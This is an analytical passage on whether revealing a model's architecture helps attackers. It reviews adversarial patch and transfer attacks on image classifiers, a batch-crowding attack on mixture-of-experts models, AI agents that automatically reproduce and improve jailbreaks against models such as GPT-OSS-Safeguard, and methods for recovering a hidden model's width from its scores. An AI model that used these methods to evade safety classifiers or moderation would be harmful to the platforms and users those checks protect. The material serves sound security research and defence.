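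The conventional attack alone caused most of the drop in ViT-B's accuracy. The new term made a clearer difference to a version that takes larger pictures, lowering its accuracy from 13.2 to 1.9 per cent. It also made a clearer difference to DETR, which finds objects in a picture by passing the output of a residual network to a transformer. In one version of DETR, a patch covering less than 0.64 per cent of the picture reduced the standard detection score from 54 to 32 with a conventional attack and to 2 with the attention attack. The team excluded detections that mostly overlapped the patch, so the system was missing objects elsewhere in the picture.

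In the same month, *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presented a similar attack, with code. The attack picks the patch that already receives the most attention and changes it to attract more. On 2,500 ImageNet pictures with one of 196 patches altered, the transformer DeiT-S labelled about 6 per cent correctly and ResNet-50 24 per cent. The larger models DeiT-B and ResNet-152 were closer, at 19 and 23 per cent. With four altered patches, none of the models got much more than 1 per cent right.

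Earlier studies had found vision transformers harder to fool than convolutional networks. Fu and colleagues confirmed this for small changes spread over the whole picture, where the transformer DeiT-S kept 54 per cent accuracy and the convolutional network ResNet-50 kept 35 per cent. Transformers also did better when the attacker could change only a few pixels in a patch, or could change all of them slightly. They did worse only when the attacker made large changes concentrated in one place.

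Both patch attacks need the target model's weights, because the attacker must follow the gradient through that model's attention layers. For comparison, Lovisotto and colleagues ran an existing random-search patch attack that needs no weights, and ViT-B still labelled 50 per cent of the pictures correctly.

An attacker needs the model's weights to run either attack directly. Knowing that a company uses a vision transformer, or even which exact architecture, isn't enough, though an attacker who knows the architecture could prepare a patch on a surrogate and hope it transfers. If the company trained the model itself, keeping the weights private blocks the direct attack. If it uses a public release unchanged, anyone who knows the release's name can get the weights, so withholding the name forces the attacker to guess.

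### Mixture-of-experts language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In an ordinary model, every token passes through all the weights of each layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has several sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Mixtral-8×7B, an open model, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token, so only 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion weights are active for each token.

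Companies that run such models usually process requests from several users together in a batch, which makes better use of the hardware. Some implementations also cap the number of tokens that each expert may take from a batch:

cap = round(k · C · N / n)

Here N is the number of tokens in the batch, n is the number of experts and k is the number of experts per token. If the router spread the tokens evenly, each expert would receive kN/n of them, so C sets how much imbalance the system tolerates. Once an expert reaches its cap, the model drops any further tokens routed to it or sends them to another expert, so one user's request can change another user's answer.

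Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) demonstrated this attack on Mixtral in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, using what they called a toy setting. The batch held eight short requests with 96 tokens in total, and they capped each expert at 38 tokens. The attacker wrote the first seven requests, and the victim's request, a simple sum, came last. The attacker's requests crowded the experts that the victim's tokens needed, which made a wrong answer more likely than the right one. The same seven requests also worked against one of two other sums. The attack failed when the victim's request came first or when the cap was at least half the batch.

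In this form, the attack requires the model's output probabilities but not its weights. It also requires a capped, order-dependent router and control over the victim's batch. Hayes and colleagues acknowledged that assuming such control was unrealistic and that the practical risk to deployed models was unclear.

An attacker can't tell from the model family's name alone whether the attack applies. Mixtral has no cap by default, so the team had to add one before the attack would work. A company can change the cap and the order of the batch without changing the experts or their weights. Keeping the architecture secret makes an attacker less sure that the attack is worth trying, but it doesn't remove the weakness if the company's service has a cap.

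Many newer attacks on language models don't depend on the model's family. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reproduced 30 published jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. They classified the attacks by how each one searches for a wording and how it disguises the request, not by architecture. All 30 worked through text alone, without the target's weights.

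Fang and colleagues then ran every attack on ten models. The attacks succeeded on average 29.5 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1, whose architecture OpenAI has not published, and 9.1 per cent of the time against GPT-OSS-120B, a mixture-of-experts model whose architecture and weights anyone can download. They suggest that the way developers tune a model to refuse requests explains some of the difference. Individual attacks succeeded between 0 and 94 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1, and one reached 82 per cent on GPT-OSS-120B.

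### The knowledge each attack requires

| Attack | Component | What the attacker needs from the target | Would withholding the architecture stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Skip connections in the surrogate | Nothing | No |
| Lovisotto and colleagues | Attention scores | Weights | Only if it hides which public weights the target uses |
| Fu and colleagues | Attention to a single patch | Weights | Only if it hides which public weights the target uses |
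| Hayes and colleagues | Capped experts | Output probabilities and a place in the victim's batch | No, though the attacker would have to guess that it applies |
| Jailbreaks in Fang and colleagues | None in particular | Access to the model's answers, in most cases | No |

None of these attacks becomes possible just because the attacker learns the exact architecture. This weakens the simplest argument for secrecy, that a seller could read "ResNet-50", look up the matching attack and run it. But this is only a handful of papers, so such attacks may still exist. Knowing the architecture could also help an attacker indirectly, by guiding the choice of surrogate.

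### From paper to working attack

Readers seldom have to write any code to run standard attacks. Fu and colleagues took two of the conventional attacks in their comparison from AdverTorch, a public library, and a third from code released by the attack's developers. Similar collections exist for attacks on language models, including EasyJailbreak and OpenRT. According to Fang and colleagues, engineers add new attacks to such collections by hand, so an attack may become available there weeks or months after the paper.

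An attack that no library includes takes more work to reuse, and the code released with papers often doesn't run. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, collected 211 papers that proposed defences against adversarial examples and had public code. After a few hours of manual effort on each, they could reproduce only 46. Most of the failures came from outdated software libraries and missing instructions. These were defence papers, but attack code from the same research community probably ages similarly.

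AI agents can now do much of this work. Fang and colleagues built a system in which one language model turns a paper into a plan, another writes the program, and a third checks the program against the plan. The system took an average of 28 minutes per attack. The reproduced attacks' success rates differed from the published rates by an average of 5.7 percentage points, with some higher and some lower.

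Eight of the 30 attacks had no usable code, so the system worked from the text alone. To measure what code adds, the team reproduced five other attacks both with and without it. Average success was 66.5 per cent from the paper alone and 86.3 per cent with the code, against 77 per cent in the original papers. The benefit ranged from about 5 percentage points for simple attacks to 49 for one with many supporting components. If an attack is simple, publishing the paper without the code may therefore do little to delay a reader who has such a system.

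Jailbreaks are easier for an agent to reuse because it can copy much of the method as text from the paper. Attacks on image classifiers require working gradients, and *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether agents can carry out such attacks. Each agent receives the code of a defended classifier, optionally the paper that describes it, and 1,000 images to alter within a fixed limit. It succeeds if the classifier's accuracy falls below half its original level. The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research code and 24 from a self-study course. Google researchers had rewritten those 24 to be easy to analyse.

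The team's agent works in four steps. It gets the classifier running in a standard form, makes it possible to compute gradients, tries a one-step attack and then extends this to projected gradient descent. In the version of March 2025, the best model on real code was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which broke 11 of the 51 defences, or about 21 per cent. It got 31 running, computed gradients for 22 and completed the one-step attack on 13, so 29 of its 40 failures came before it had computed any gradients. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library.

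The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75 per cent of the course exercises but only 13 per cent of the real defences. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported higher scores in the conference version that July. Claude Opus 4 broke 79 per cent of the exercises and 30 per cent of the real defences, and the best combination of agents broke 87 and 37 per cent. Nobody appears to have published a score for a 2026 model on the same benchmark. Models have improved so much since mid-2025 that 37 per cent is better read as a minimum for what agents can do now than as an estimate of it.

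Access to published work made little difference in those tests. Published attacks had already broken some of the defences, but giving the agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly raise its success rate. Carlini and colleagues concluded that the models could not yet make full use of it. The paper describing the defence didn't help either, because the agent usually got stuck on the code before the description became useful. Cost was not much of an obstacle, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

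*Claudini* (2026) shows that AI agents can use published attacks on language models to develop stronger ones. The agents started with a library of existing attacks, the results of those attacks and a program that scored new ones under a fixed computing budget. Without human help, they repeatedly proposed a method, tested it and added it to the library. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model, their best attack succeeded on up to 80 per cent of a set of dangerous requests that they had not used in development. The team also compared more than 30 existing methods, none of which exceeded 50 per cent. The agents' attacks need the target's weights, so the results don't show what an agent could do with only the name of an architecture.

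Agents also change who benefits from publication. In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, a seller who couldn't program an attack from a paper used to be outside the group that gains most, but an agent that does the programming puts the seller in that group. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their system may lower the barrier to misuse in this way. Records of real attacks are needed to establish whether criminals actually work from such papers.

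### Whether the papers help defenders

Critics say attack papers help attackers. The usual reply is that defenders also read them and learn which component to fix, but how convincing this is depends on the component.

Hayes and colleagues traced their attack on mixture-of-experts models to the cap on how many tokens each expert can process and the dependence of routing on the rest of the batch. The attack failed without the cap, because no user's tokens could crowd out another's. Removing the cap takes more memory and computation, so they also tested three less demanding repairs: shuffling the order of requests in each batch, raising the cap, and choosing experts partly at random. The attack failed against each one, but they offered no guarantee for these repairs, and a stronger attack designed to get around them might succeed.

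In this case, publication probably helps defenders more than attackers, because a company can look up whether its own experts have a cap, while an outsider has to guess. The tests used a modified copy of Mixtral rather than a commercial service, but the finding led directly to a repair, shuffling the batch, that a company could make without retraining its model.

Vision transformers are harder to fix, because attention is central to how they work. Fu and colleagues tried adversarial training on a small transformer. Its accuracy against one altered patch rose from 4 to 22 per cent, but against four patches it stayed below 1 per cent. The finding can help a company choose a model even without a repair. If Pellworth had switched to a vision transformer because earlier studies found the family more robust, it might have become more vulnerable to sellers who paste a small pattern onto a photograph.

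The target of a skip-connection attack may have no component to fix. Pellworth could replace its ResNet-50 with a network that has no skip connections, but the seller could still prepare pictures on a DenseNet. The company would have to make its classifier harder to fool in general. In Wu and colleagues' tests, examples from DenseNet-201 fooled an ordinary Inception V3 on 65 per cent of pictures and an adversarially trained version on 41 per cent.

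## Experiments on how much a matching architecture helps an attacker

Knowing a target's architecture could help an attacker choose a surrogate. A seller who knows that Pellworth uses a ResNet-50 might do better preparing pictures on another ResNet-50 than on a vision transformer. Researchers have tested this by running the same attack on different surrogates and counting how often the resulting inputs fool the target.

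### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for what a surrogate is worth. Let ℓ be the target's loss on a picture x. If the attacker adds a small change δ, the loss becomes approximately

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ⟨δ, ∇ℓ(x)⟩

The attacker has only the gradient of the surrogate's loss, ∇ℓ̂. Suppose the change may have a total length of at most ε, measured as ordinary straight-line distance. The change that raises the surrogate's loss most is then a step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient:

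δ = ε · ∇ℓ̂ / ‖∇ℓ̂‖

Putting this δ into the first formula gives the rise in the target's loss:

Δℓ ≈ ε · ⟨∇ℓ̂, ∇ℓ⟩ / ‖∇ℓ̂‖ = ε · ‖∇ℓ‖ · cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients. Its cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If an attacker has the target's weights, cos θ is 1 and the loss rises by the full ε · ‖∇ℓ‖. A transfer attack raises the loss by cos θ times that amount.

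Suppose Pellworth's classifier is 90 per cent sure that a photograph shows a prohibited item. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so the loss here is 0.105. The picture gets past the classifier if that probability falls below a half, when the loss exceeds 0.693. Suppose also that the target's gradient has length 2 and ε is 0.5, so a white-box attack would raise the loss by 1. A well-aligned surrogate, with a cosine of 0.8, raises the loss by 0.8 to 0.905. The classifier's confidence falls to 40 per cent and the listing goes through. A poorly aligned surrogate, with a cosine of 0.1, raises the loss only to 0.205, and the classifier blocks the picture with 81 per cent confidence. To raise the loss as much as with the well-aligned surrogate, the seller would need a change eight times as large, and the approximation may fail over that distance.

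A cosine of 0.1 is still better than chance, because two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour picture typically have a cosine with an absolute value of about 0.02.

If the limit applies to each colour value separately, as in most of the attacks described so far, the attacker needs only the sign of each number in the gradient. Changing a value raises the target's loss if the surrogate has the right sign for it and lowers the loss otherwise. If all the values matter equally and the surrogate gets 60 per cent of the signs right, the attack raises the loss by 20 per cent (60 minus 40) of the amount a white-box attack would.

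The formula includes the length of the target's gradient but has no term for architecture. That length depends only on the target, so some targets are easier to fool whichever surrogate the attacker uses.

Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on models that distinguish handwritten eights from nines. They trained six types of classifier, including support vector machines (a simpler kind of classifier), random forests and small neural networks, each in a simple and a complex version. The surrogates learned from different pictures than the targets did, and the attacker sent the targets no queries. Transfer attacks came closer to the white-box result when the surrogate's and target's gradients were better aligned, and the same held for software that detects malicious Android apps. An attacker cannot measure this alignment in advance, because that requires the target's gradient.

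On average, the simpler surrogates worked better, even with a fifth of the training data. A complex model's loss rises and falls irregularly as the picture changes, so an attack can stop at a peak that exists only in the surrogate. Demontis and colleagues concluded that an attacker with a little similar data could fool most of these classifiers while knowing almost nothing about them. However, their neural networks had only two hidden layers, far fewer than the dozens in commercial image models.

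Knowledge of the target was more useful for poisoning attacks, in which the attacker corrupts the training data. The best surrogates for these attacks were generally trained with a complexity penalty similar to the target's, and Demontis and colleagues recommended that attackers find out how strong the target's penalty was. The penalty's strength is a training setting, which a company could reveal or withhold separately from the architecture.

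### Matching and mismatched surrogates

Alecci and colleagues found the clearest advantage for a matching architecture. They collected photographs for three tasks: telling cats from dogs, men from women, and bikes from motorbikes. For each task they built one set of 10,000 pictures from Bing and another from Google. On each set they trained three architectures, AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11, with four class balances from equal classes to a ratio of 20 to 80. This gave 72 models, 24 per task.

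Each model served as the surrogate against all 24 models for its task, under seven attacks that search for an effective change, which made 12,096 tests. Another 864 tests used simple edits, such as blurring the picture or covering part of it with a black square, for a total of 12,960.

The attacks did better in the four cases where the surrogate and target had the same architecture. Alecci and colleagues describe the attacks as almost unsuccessful in the other four. The strongest attack, TI-FGSM, was the only one designed to transfer. On the task of telling men from women, it succeeded nearly every time in four of the eight cases. A surrogate that shared only the target's architecture also did better than one that shared the target's data source and class balance but not its architecture.

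One of the four matching cases is not a transfer test, because the surrogate and the target are the same model. It accounts for only 24 of the 192 same-architecture pairings per task, so it cannot explain the whole difference. The mismatched attacks also failed even though Alecci and colleagues allowed changes of up to 30 per cent of the colour range, far more than the 16 steps out of 255 (about 6 per cent) in Wu and colleagues' tests. When Alecci and colleagues compared each simple edit with each of the seven attacks, the edit did better 24 to 30 per cent of the time, depending on the task, and mostly where the architectures differed.

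Other experiments found a smaller advantage, so Pellworth's blog post may have helped the seller less than this pattern suggests. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) used five architectures and trained the surrogates separately from the targets, so a matching pair shared a design but not weights. They saved copies of each surrogate throughout its training and prepared attacks on many of them. The attacks changed each colour value by at most 5 per cent of its range.

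Miller and Vosoughi first experimented on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Images altered to fool a fully trained surrogate, a ResNet18, reduced another ResNet18's accuracy to 15.6 per cent. The same images reduced DenseNet121's accuracy to 15.9 per cent, SENet18's to 16.0 and MobileNetV2's to 18.8, so the matching target was hardly easier to fool than these three. Only GoogLeNet did clearly better, at 26.6 per cent. When they used a partly trained copy of the surrogate instead, accuracy fell to between 2.2 and 5.6 per cent on all five targets. Stopping the surrogate's training early therefore helped the attack more than matching the target's architecture.

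Miller and Vosoughi concluded that, contrary to what earlier work had assumed, a fully trained surrogate with the target's architecture is not the worst case for a defender. Their results on ImageNet, which has larger pictures and 1,000 classes, support this less strongly. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each target still labelled correctly, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

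| Target | Same architecture, fully trained | Best other architecture, fully trained | Best other architecture, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 4.4 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| SENet18 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 4.6 | 15.6 | 11.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 18.1 | 24.1 | 18.2 |
| DenseNet121 | 8.5 | 15.1 | 12.6 |

A model with a different architecture, trained with early stopping, clearly beat a fully trained model with the matching architecture on only one of the five targets, SENet18, which is a close relative of ResNet18. It did about as well on two other targets and worse on the remaining two.

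These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much knowing the target's architecture helps an attacker. An attacker who knows nothing about the target could always use a ResNet18 surrogate, stopped early, which leaves the other four architectures with an average accuracy of 11.2 per cent. An attacker who knows each target's architecture and uses a matching surrogate, also stopped early, reduces accuracy to 5.1 per cent, about 6 percentage points lower. Knowing the architecture would help more if the attacker would otherwise choose a poor surrogate, since a MobileNetV2 surrogate left the other four targets at 26.7 per cent. But an attacker can avoid that mistake by first testing surrogates against each other on a private computer.

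Alignment explained only part of the benefit of early stopping. In many cases, attacks became weaker as the surrogate trained longer, even though its gradients stayed about as well aligned with the target's. The surrogate's loss also became more sharply curved, which fits Demontis and colleagues' explanation that attacks get stuck on peaks that the target doesn't share.

### Attacks on commercial image services

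In laboratory experiments, researchers know which surrogates match the target. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) instead attacked four commercial services whose architectures they did not know: Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. For each of two tasks, recognising objects and classifying gender, they altered each of 200 pictures in 180 ways, producing 36,000 adversarial examples. The 180 ways came from combining nine attacks with different surrogates and training methods.

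Success rates were much lower than in most laboratory tests. Across all the settings that used ResNet surrogates, the object-recognition attacks fooled Google's service an average of 23.2 per cent of the time, Baidu's 19.3, Amazon's 7.1 and Alibaba's 6.4. The team warned against ranking the services by these numbers, because each service uses its own labels, which the team had to match to the ImageNet classes by hand.

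Mao and colleagues compared a ResNet, a VGG and an Inception network as surrogates and found no dominant architecture. The evidence for this finding is more limited than the size of the study suggests, because 162 of the 180 settings used ResNets. Across those settings, the service under attack explained about 64 per cent of the variation in success rates for object recognition, and the choice of attack explained another 24 per cent. The surrogate's pre-training and training data together explained about 1 per cent, and the number of layers in the ResNet explained almost nothing.

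Depth did matter for VGG surrogates, but not in a way an attacker could easily predict. VGG-16 fooled the services 7.8 percentage points more often than VGG-11, while VGG-13 and VGG-19 did no better than VGG-11. The team concluded that training a good surrogate takes trial and error. They also found that a simple one-step attack transferred better than stronger multi-step attacks, perhaps because the latter rely on details that only the surrogate has.

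Another test casts doubt on how much the surrogate's gradients contributed. Mao and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every colour value by a tenth of its range, repeating this until the noise fooled their own surrogate or they had tried 1,000 times. Without using gradients, the resulting pictures fooled Google's service 39.1 per cent of the time, Baidu's 36.7, Alibaba's 25.4 and Amazon's 16.5. They did better than many of the gradient-based attacks under the same limit, so the services seem to have been reacting partly to the amount of noise.

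Alecci and colleagues compared matching surrogates with mismatched ones. Mao and colleagues could not do so, because they didn't know whether any of their surrogates matched, so their results need not conflict with those of Alecci and colleagues, though they appear to. If all four services ran unusual private designs, all 180 settings were mismatches, and Alecci and colleagues' results would predict low success rates with no clear winner. The commercial tests therefore show that an attacker can sometimes succeed without knowing the architecture, but not how much knowing it would have helped.

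The choice of attack probably explains some of the remaining disagreement. Most of the attacks in Alecci and colleagues' tests were not designed to transfer, and attacks that fit the surrogate closely lose the most effectiveness when the target is different. Miller and Vosoughi made their surrogates easier to generalise from, and a mismatch then reduced the attacks' success by less. As transfer methods improve, knowing which architecture a target uses may become less useful to an attacker.

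### Model family and training method

A company might reveal only the family of its model, for example that it uses a vision transformer. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this would help an attacker. The experiment took three sizes of model from each of four families, two convolutional (ResNet and ConvNeXt) and two transformer (ViT and Swin), and used each of the 12 models as the surrogate against all 12. Of the 144 pairings, 12 matched a model with itself, 24 matched different models from the same family, and 108 matched models from different families.

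Attacks transferred noticeably within every family, but unevenly between families. Of the other three families, ResNet had the best transfer with ConvNeXt, as one might expect since both are convolutional. Attacks also transferred well between ConvNeXt and the Swin transformers, although their basic mechanisms differ. ConvNeXt borrows many design choices from transformers, which may be part of the reason. Zheng and colleagues concluded that similarity of architecture is informative but does not reliably predict transfer.

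They instead proposed measuring how closely the adversarial changes that fool one model resemble those that fool the other. This measure followed the success rates closely. It is of limited use to the seller, though, because comparing a surrogate with Pellworth's classifier this way would require querying the classifier, which a transfer attack is meant to avoid.

How a company trains its model can matter more than its architecture family. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one, using 5,000 ImageNet pictures and changing no colour value by more than 4 steps out of 255. Eleven of the thirteen attacks succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time against the ordinary network, but none reached 17 per cent against the adversarially trained one. A seller who knew only that Pellworth used a ResNet-50 therefore could not tell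 whether it would be easy or hard to attack.

Djilani and colleagues then varied the surrogate's training while keeping its architecture fixed. For single-surrogate attacks, they prepared pictures on ordinary and adversarially trained versions of WideResNet-101-2, a wide residual network. For attacks that combine several surrogates, they added adversarially trained models to the group. The adversarially trained surrogates did worse by an average of 35 percentage points against the ordinary ResNet-50, but better by an average of 6.4 points against adversarially trained targets.

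An attack called Ghost Networks fooled one target, an adversarially trained transformer called Swin-L, 0.5 per cent of the time when it used the ordinary surrogate and 8.2 per cent of the time when it used the adversarially trained one. Both surrogates were convolutional, so neither matched the target's architecture, and the improvement must have come from the training. Gradient comparisons on 1,000 pictures support this explanation. The gradients of adversarially trained targets lined up better with those of adversarially trained surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different.

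A company that discloses that it has trained its model to resist attacks therefore helps attackers, who can then choose a suitable surrogate. But the training protects the company far more than the disclosure harms it. The best attack on Swin-L still succeeded only about 12.5 per cent of the time, whereas several attacks on the ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time.

Architecture made little difference among the strongest defended models. Djilani and colleagues tested ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, and Swin-L, a transformer, after the same kind of adversarial training. Attacks prepared using only ordinary surrogate models succeeded about 1 per cent of the time or less against both. The Square attack, which needs no surrogate but sends the target many queries, succeeded about 8.6 per cent of the time against each.

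### Shared starting weights

Two models with the same architecture may also have started from the same publicly released model. After a little fine-tuning, they still share most of what that model had learned.

The chain rule shows why this matters. Suppose Pellworth and the seller both keep the early layers of a public network frozen. Those layers turn a picture into an internal representation, and J is the matrix of derivatives that describes how the representation responds to each colour value. Let g be the gradient of Pellworth's loss with respect to the representation, and ĝ the gradient of the seller's. The gradients with respect to the picture are then

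∇ℓ = Jᵀg and ∇ℓ̂ = Jᵀĝ

Both gradients pass through the same matrix. Suppose the representation has only two numbers, and the frozen layers are ten times as sensitive in the first as in the second. If g is (1, 1) and ĝ is (1, −1), the gradients in the later layers are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. After the shared layers, they become (10, 1) and (10, −1), measured along two perpendicular directions in the picture, and their cosine rises to 99/101, or about 0.98. They are now almost perfectly aligned because both networks respond strongly to the same changes in the picture.

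This can also work against the attacker. If ĝ were (−1, 1), the same calculation would give −0.98 and the seller's changes would make the classifier more confident in the correct label. The crude attack that Arakelyan and colleagues tried on public backbones avoids this risk because it doesn't use the later layers.

Shared weights may also explain why matching helped so much in Alecci and colleagues' tests. They fine-tuned existing networks, so all their ResNet18s probably started from the same public weights, as did their AlexNets and VGG11s. If so, a surrogate that matched the target's architecture also matched its starting weights, and the tests could not separate the two effects. Miller and Vosoughi's pairs had different weights, and the advantage they found for a matching architecture was smaller and less consistent.

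Starting a surrogate from public weights is not enough if the target did not start from the same ones. Mao and colleagues compared surrogates pre-trained on ImageNet with surrogates that had no pre-training. The pre-trained surrogates were more accurate, but they fooled the commercial services 1.8 percentage points less often in object recognition. In gender classification they fooled the services slightly more often, by 1.3 to 1.9 points. The services' own starting weights are unknown, but they probably do not come from a public ImageNet model, because these companies have much more data.

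If Pellworth's engineer had written "we trained a ResNet-50 from scratch", the disclosure might have helped the seller by a few percentage points, going by Miller and Vosoughi's figures. The engineer instead named the public release and said that the early layers were frozen, which gave the seller most of J.

### Several surrogates in place of knowledge

An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can prepare one picture on several surrogates at once and follow the average of their gradients. The formula for transfer suggests why this might work. Suppose each surrogate's gradient has a cosine of c with the target's, and the rest of each gradient points in a direction unrelated to those of the other surrogates. Averaging n gradients of equal length keeps the part they have in common, while the unrelated parts mostly cancel. The average has a cosine with the target's gradient of

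c / √(c² + (1 − c²)/n)

With c = 0.1, one surrogate gives a cosine of 0.1, ten give 0.30 and a hundred give 0.71. The seller in the prohibited-item example needed a cosine of about 0.59 to get the picture past the classifier, which would take around fifty such surrogates. With c = 0.3, five would nearly be enough. The benefit should be smaller in practice because real surrogates share some of their errors, particularly if they come from one family or one public release, so a varied group is more useful than a large one.

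*Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) uses probabilities to represent what the attacker doesn't know about the target model. Even an attacker who knows the architecture and the training data doesn't know the weights, because training starts from random values and processes the data in random order. The attacker can generate many plausible sets of weights and look for a change to the input that lowers the average probability of the correct label. If the architecture is also unknown, the attacker averages over candidate architectures too, counting each in proportion to how plausible it is. A seller who thinks there is an even chance that Pellworth uses ResNet-50 would count that network as half of the average and divide the other half among the alternatives.

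Training many networks separately takes a lot of computation. Gubri and colleagues instead collected many sets of weights from a single training run by repeatedly raising the learning rate and letting the network settle again. On ImageNet, an attacker who knew the architecture had to train between four and five networks separately to match this method, using more than two and a half times as much computation.

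Gubri and colleagues compared this method with a single surrogate, using the same amount of computation for each. When the attacker knew the target's architecture, the method raised success rates by 1.6 to 82.0 percentage points, depending on the attack and the data. When the attacker didn't know the architecture and none of the surrogates had it, the change ranged from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 83.2. The method can thus help about as much without the architecture as with it, but these ranges don't show whether an attacker without the architecture was as successful as one who had it. Gubri and colleagues assumed that both attackers knew the target's training data.

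In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, the strongest of 98 combined attacks also used several surrogates. It averaged their outputs and applied many transformations to each picture while searching for a change. On ImageNet it fooled the targets an average of 78.5 per cent of the time. Combinations that included the same transformations averaged 75.1 per cent, so the transformations probably accounted for most of the success rate and the extra surrogates added a few points.

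A group of surrogates with varied architectures can still fail almost completely if none of them was trained like the target. Djilani and colleagues tested an attack called BASES, which combines ten ordinarily trained networks from different families and uses the target's answers to adjust how much each one counts. It fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 about 81 per cent of the time, but the adversarially trained Swin-L only 1.3 per cent of the time. When the team added adversarially trained surrogates, the success rate on Swin-L rose to 12.6 per cent. One of the added surrogates was a smaller Swin model, so the matching family may have contributed to the improvement.

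The seller could therefore use a varied set of public networks in place of much of what the blog post says about the architecture, though this would take more computing. The set would be a poorer replacement for the name of the release, unless it happened to include that release or a model fine-tuned from it. A seller would try popular releases first.

All of these experiments used image classifiers or other models with a fixed set of labels, and the results may not carry over to closed language models. Djilani and colleagues left out large general-purpose models such as GPT and LLaMA. Models that accept pictures as well as text are the closest to those tested, because the formula for alignment still applies to the picture. *As Firm As Their Foundations* found substantial transfer to such models. The formula is less useful for text, which an attacker cannot change in small steps.

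## Experiments on recovering a hidden architecture

If Pellworth's engineer had never written the blog post, the seller could still have tried to work out the architecture from outside, which researchers call architecture extraction. Researchers have done this using a model's answers, its response time, the magnetic field around a graphics card and the files on a phone. People who follow Kerckhoffs's principle expect such attempts to succeed eventually. The attempts vary enormously in cost and in the value of what they recover.

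### Image classifiers and their answers

*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2017) describes a network trained to recognise the design of other networks. The researchers trained 10,000 small classifiers to read handwritten digits, varying twelve attributes. Eight concerned the architecture, such as the number of layers, and the others the training procedure and data. The researchers discarded the less accurate classifiers, ran 100 images through each of 5,000 others, and trained a "metamodel" to guess the attributes from the outputs. They then tested it on 1,000 classifiers it had not seen.

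When these classifiers returned a probability for every digit, the metamodel predicted 73.4 per cent of the attributes correctly, against 34.9 per cent by chance. Optimising the 100 pictures as well raised this to 80.1 per cent. The metamodel almost always detected max pooling, a step that shrinks the maps inside the network, but predicted the rough number of weights correctly only 45 per cent of the time.

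When the metamodel was given only each classifier's most likely digit, its score fell to 39.5 per cent, barely better than chance, because accurate classifiers mostly agree on the right answer and differ in how they rank the wrong ones. Pellworth tells the seller only whether it has blocked a listing, so ordinary uploads would reveal little about its network.

An attacker can learn more from a single label by submitting a specially made picture. Oh and colleagues optimised one picture so that classifiers with max pooling would label it 1 and those without would label it 0. That one label correctly showed whether a classifier used max pooling 94.8 per cent of the time. To do the same to Pellworth, the seller would need a large collection of similar classifiers and would have to upload a picture that looks nothing like a second-hand sofa.

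For larger photographs, the team used 19 public ImageNet networks from five families. The metamodel identified the right family 90.4 per cent of the time after 100 queries with ordinary pictures, compared with 20 per cent by chance. It only had to choose among these five families, which always included the right one.

Oh and colleagues also measured how much knowing the target's family helped an attacker make it mislabel pictures. When they didn't know the family, they prepared pictures using one network from each family, and the targets mislabelled 82.2 per cent of them. This rose to 85.7 per cent when they used the family the metamodel predicted, close to the 86.2 per cent for the true family. When they used the target's own weights, the rate was 100 per cent.

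The gain averaged 3.5 points but varied widely between families. Against ResNets, pictures prepared on other ResNets succeeded 87 per cent of the time, 12 points more than pictures prepared on the mixed group. Against SqueezeNets, a family of very small networks, pictures prepared on other SqueezeNets did 6 points worse than those prepared on the mixed group. A seller facing a ResNet-50 would therefore have gained more from identifying the family than most attackers would.

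### Why a language model's scores reveal its width

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score as a possible next token. The last layer computes these scores, called logits, from a list of d numbers that represents the text so far:

z = W h

Here h is the list of d numbers, z is the list of scores, and W is a weight matrix with one row per token and d columns. The number d is the model's hidden dimension, or width. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while d is usually a few thousand.

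Consider a toy model with four tokens and a width of 2. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1), and suppose that three prompts produce the lists (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 5). The model's scores are then:

| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 5 |

An outsider who sees only this table can work out the width by finding the table's rank, which is the smallest number of columns that can be mixed to produce all the others. The third column is exactly twice the first plus the second, and every further prompt will also give a mixture of the first two columns, because h has only two numbers to vary. The rank is therefore 2.

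In general, if H holds the lists for many prompts side by side, the table of scores is

Q = W H, so rank(Q) ≤ d

The rank reaches d once the attacker has collected scores for at least d sufficiently varied prompts, provided that no column of W is a linear combination of the others. The attacker needs scores for only somewhat more than d tokens, not the whole vocabulary. Commercial services usually return log probabilities instead of scores. For any one prompt, the two differ by the same constant for every token, so subtracting one token's value from all the others removes that constant.

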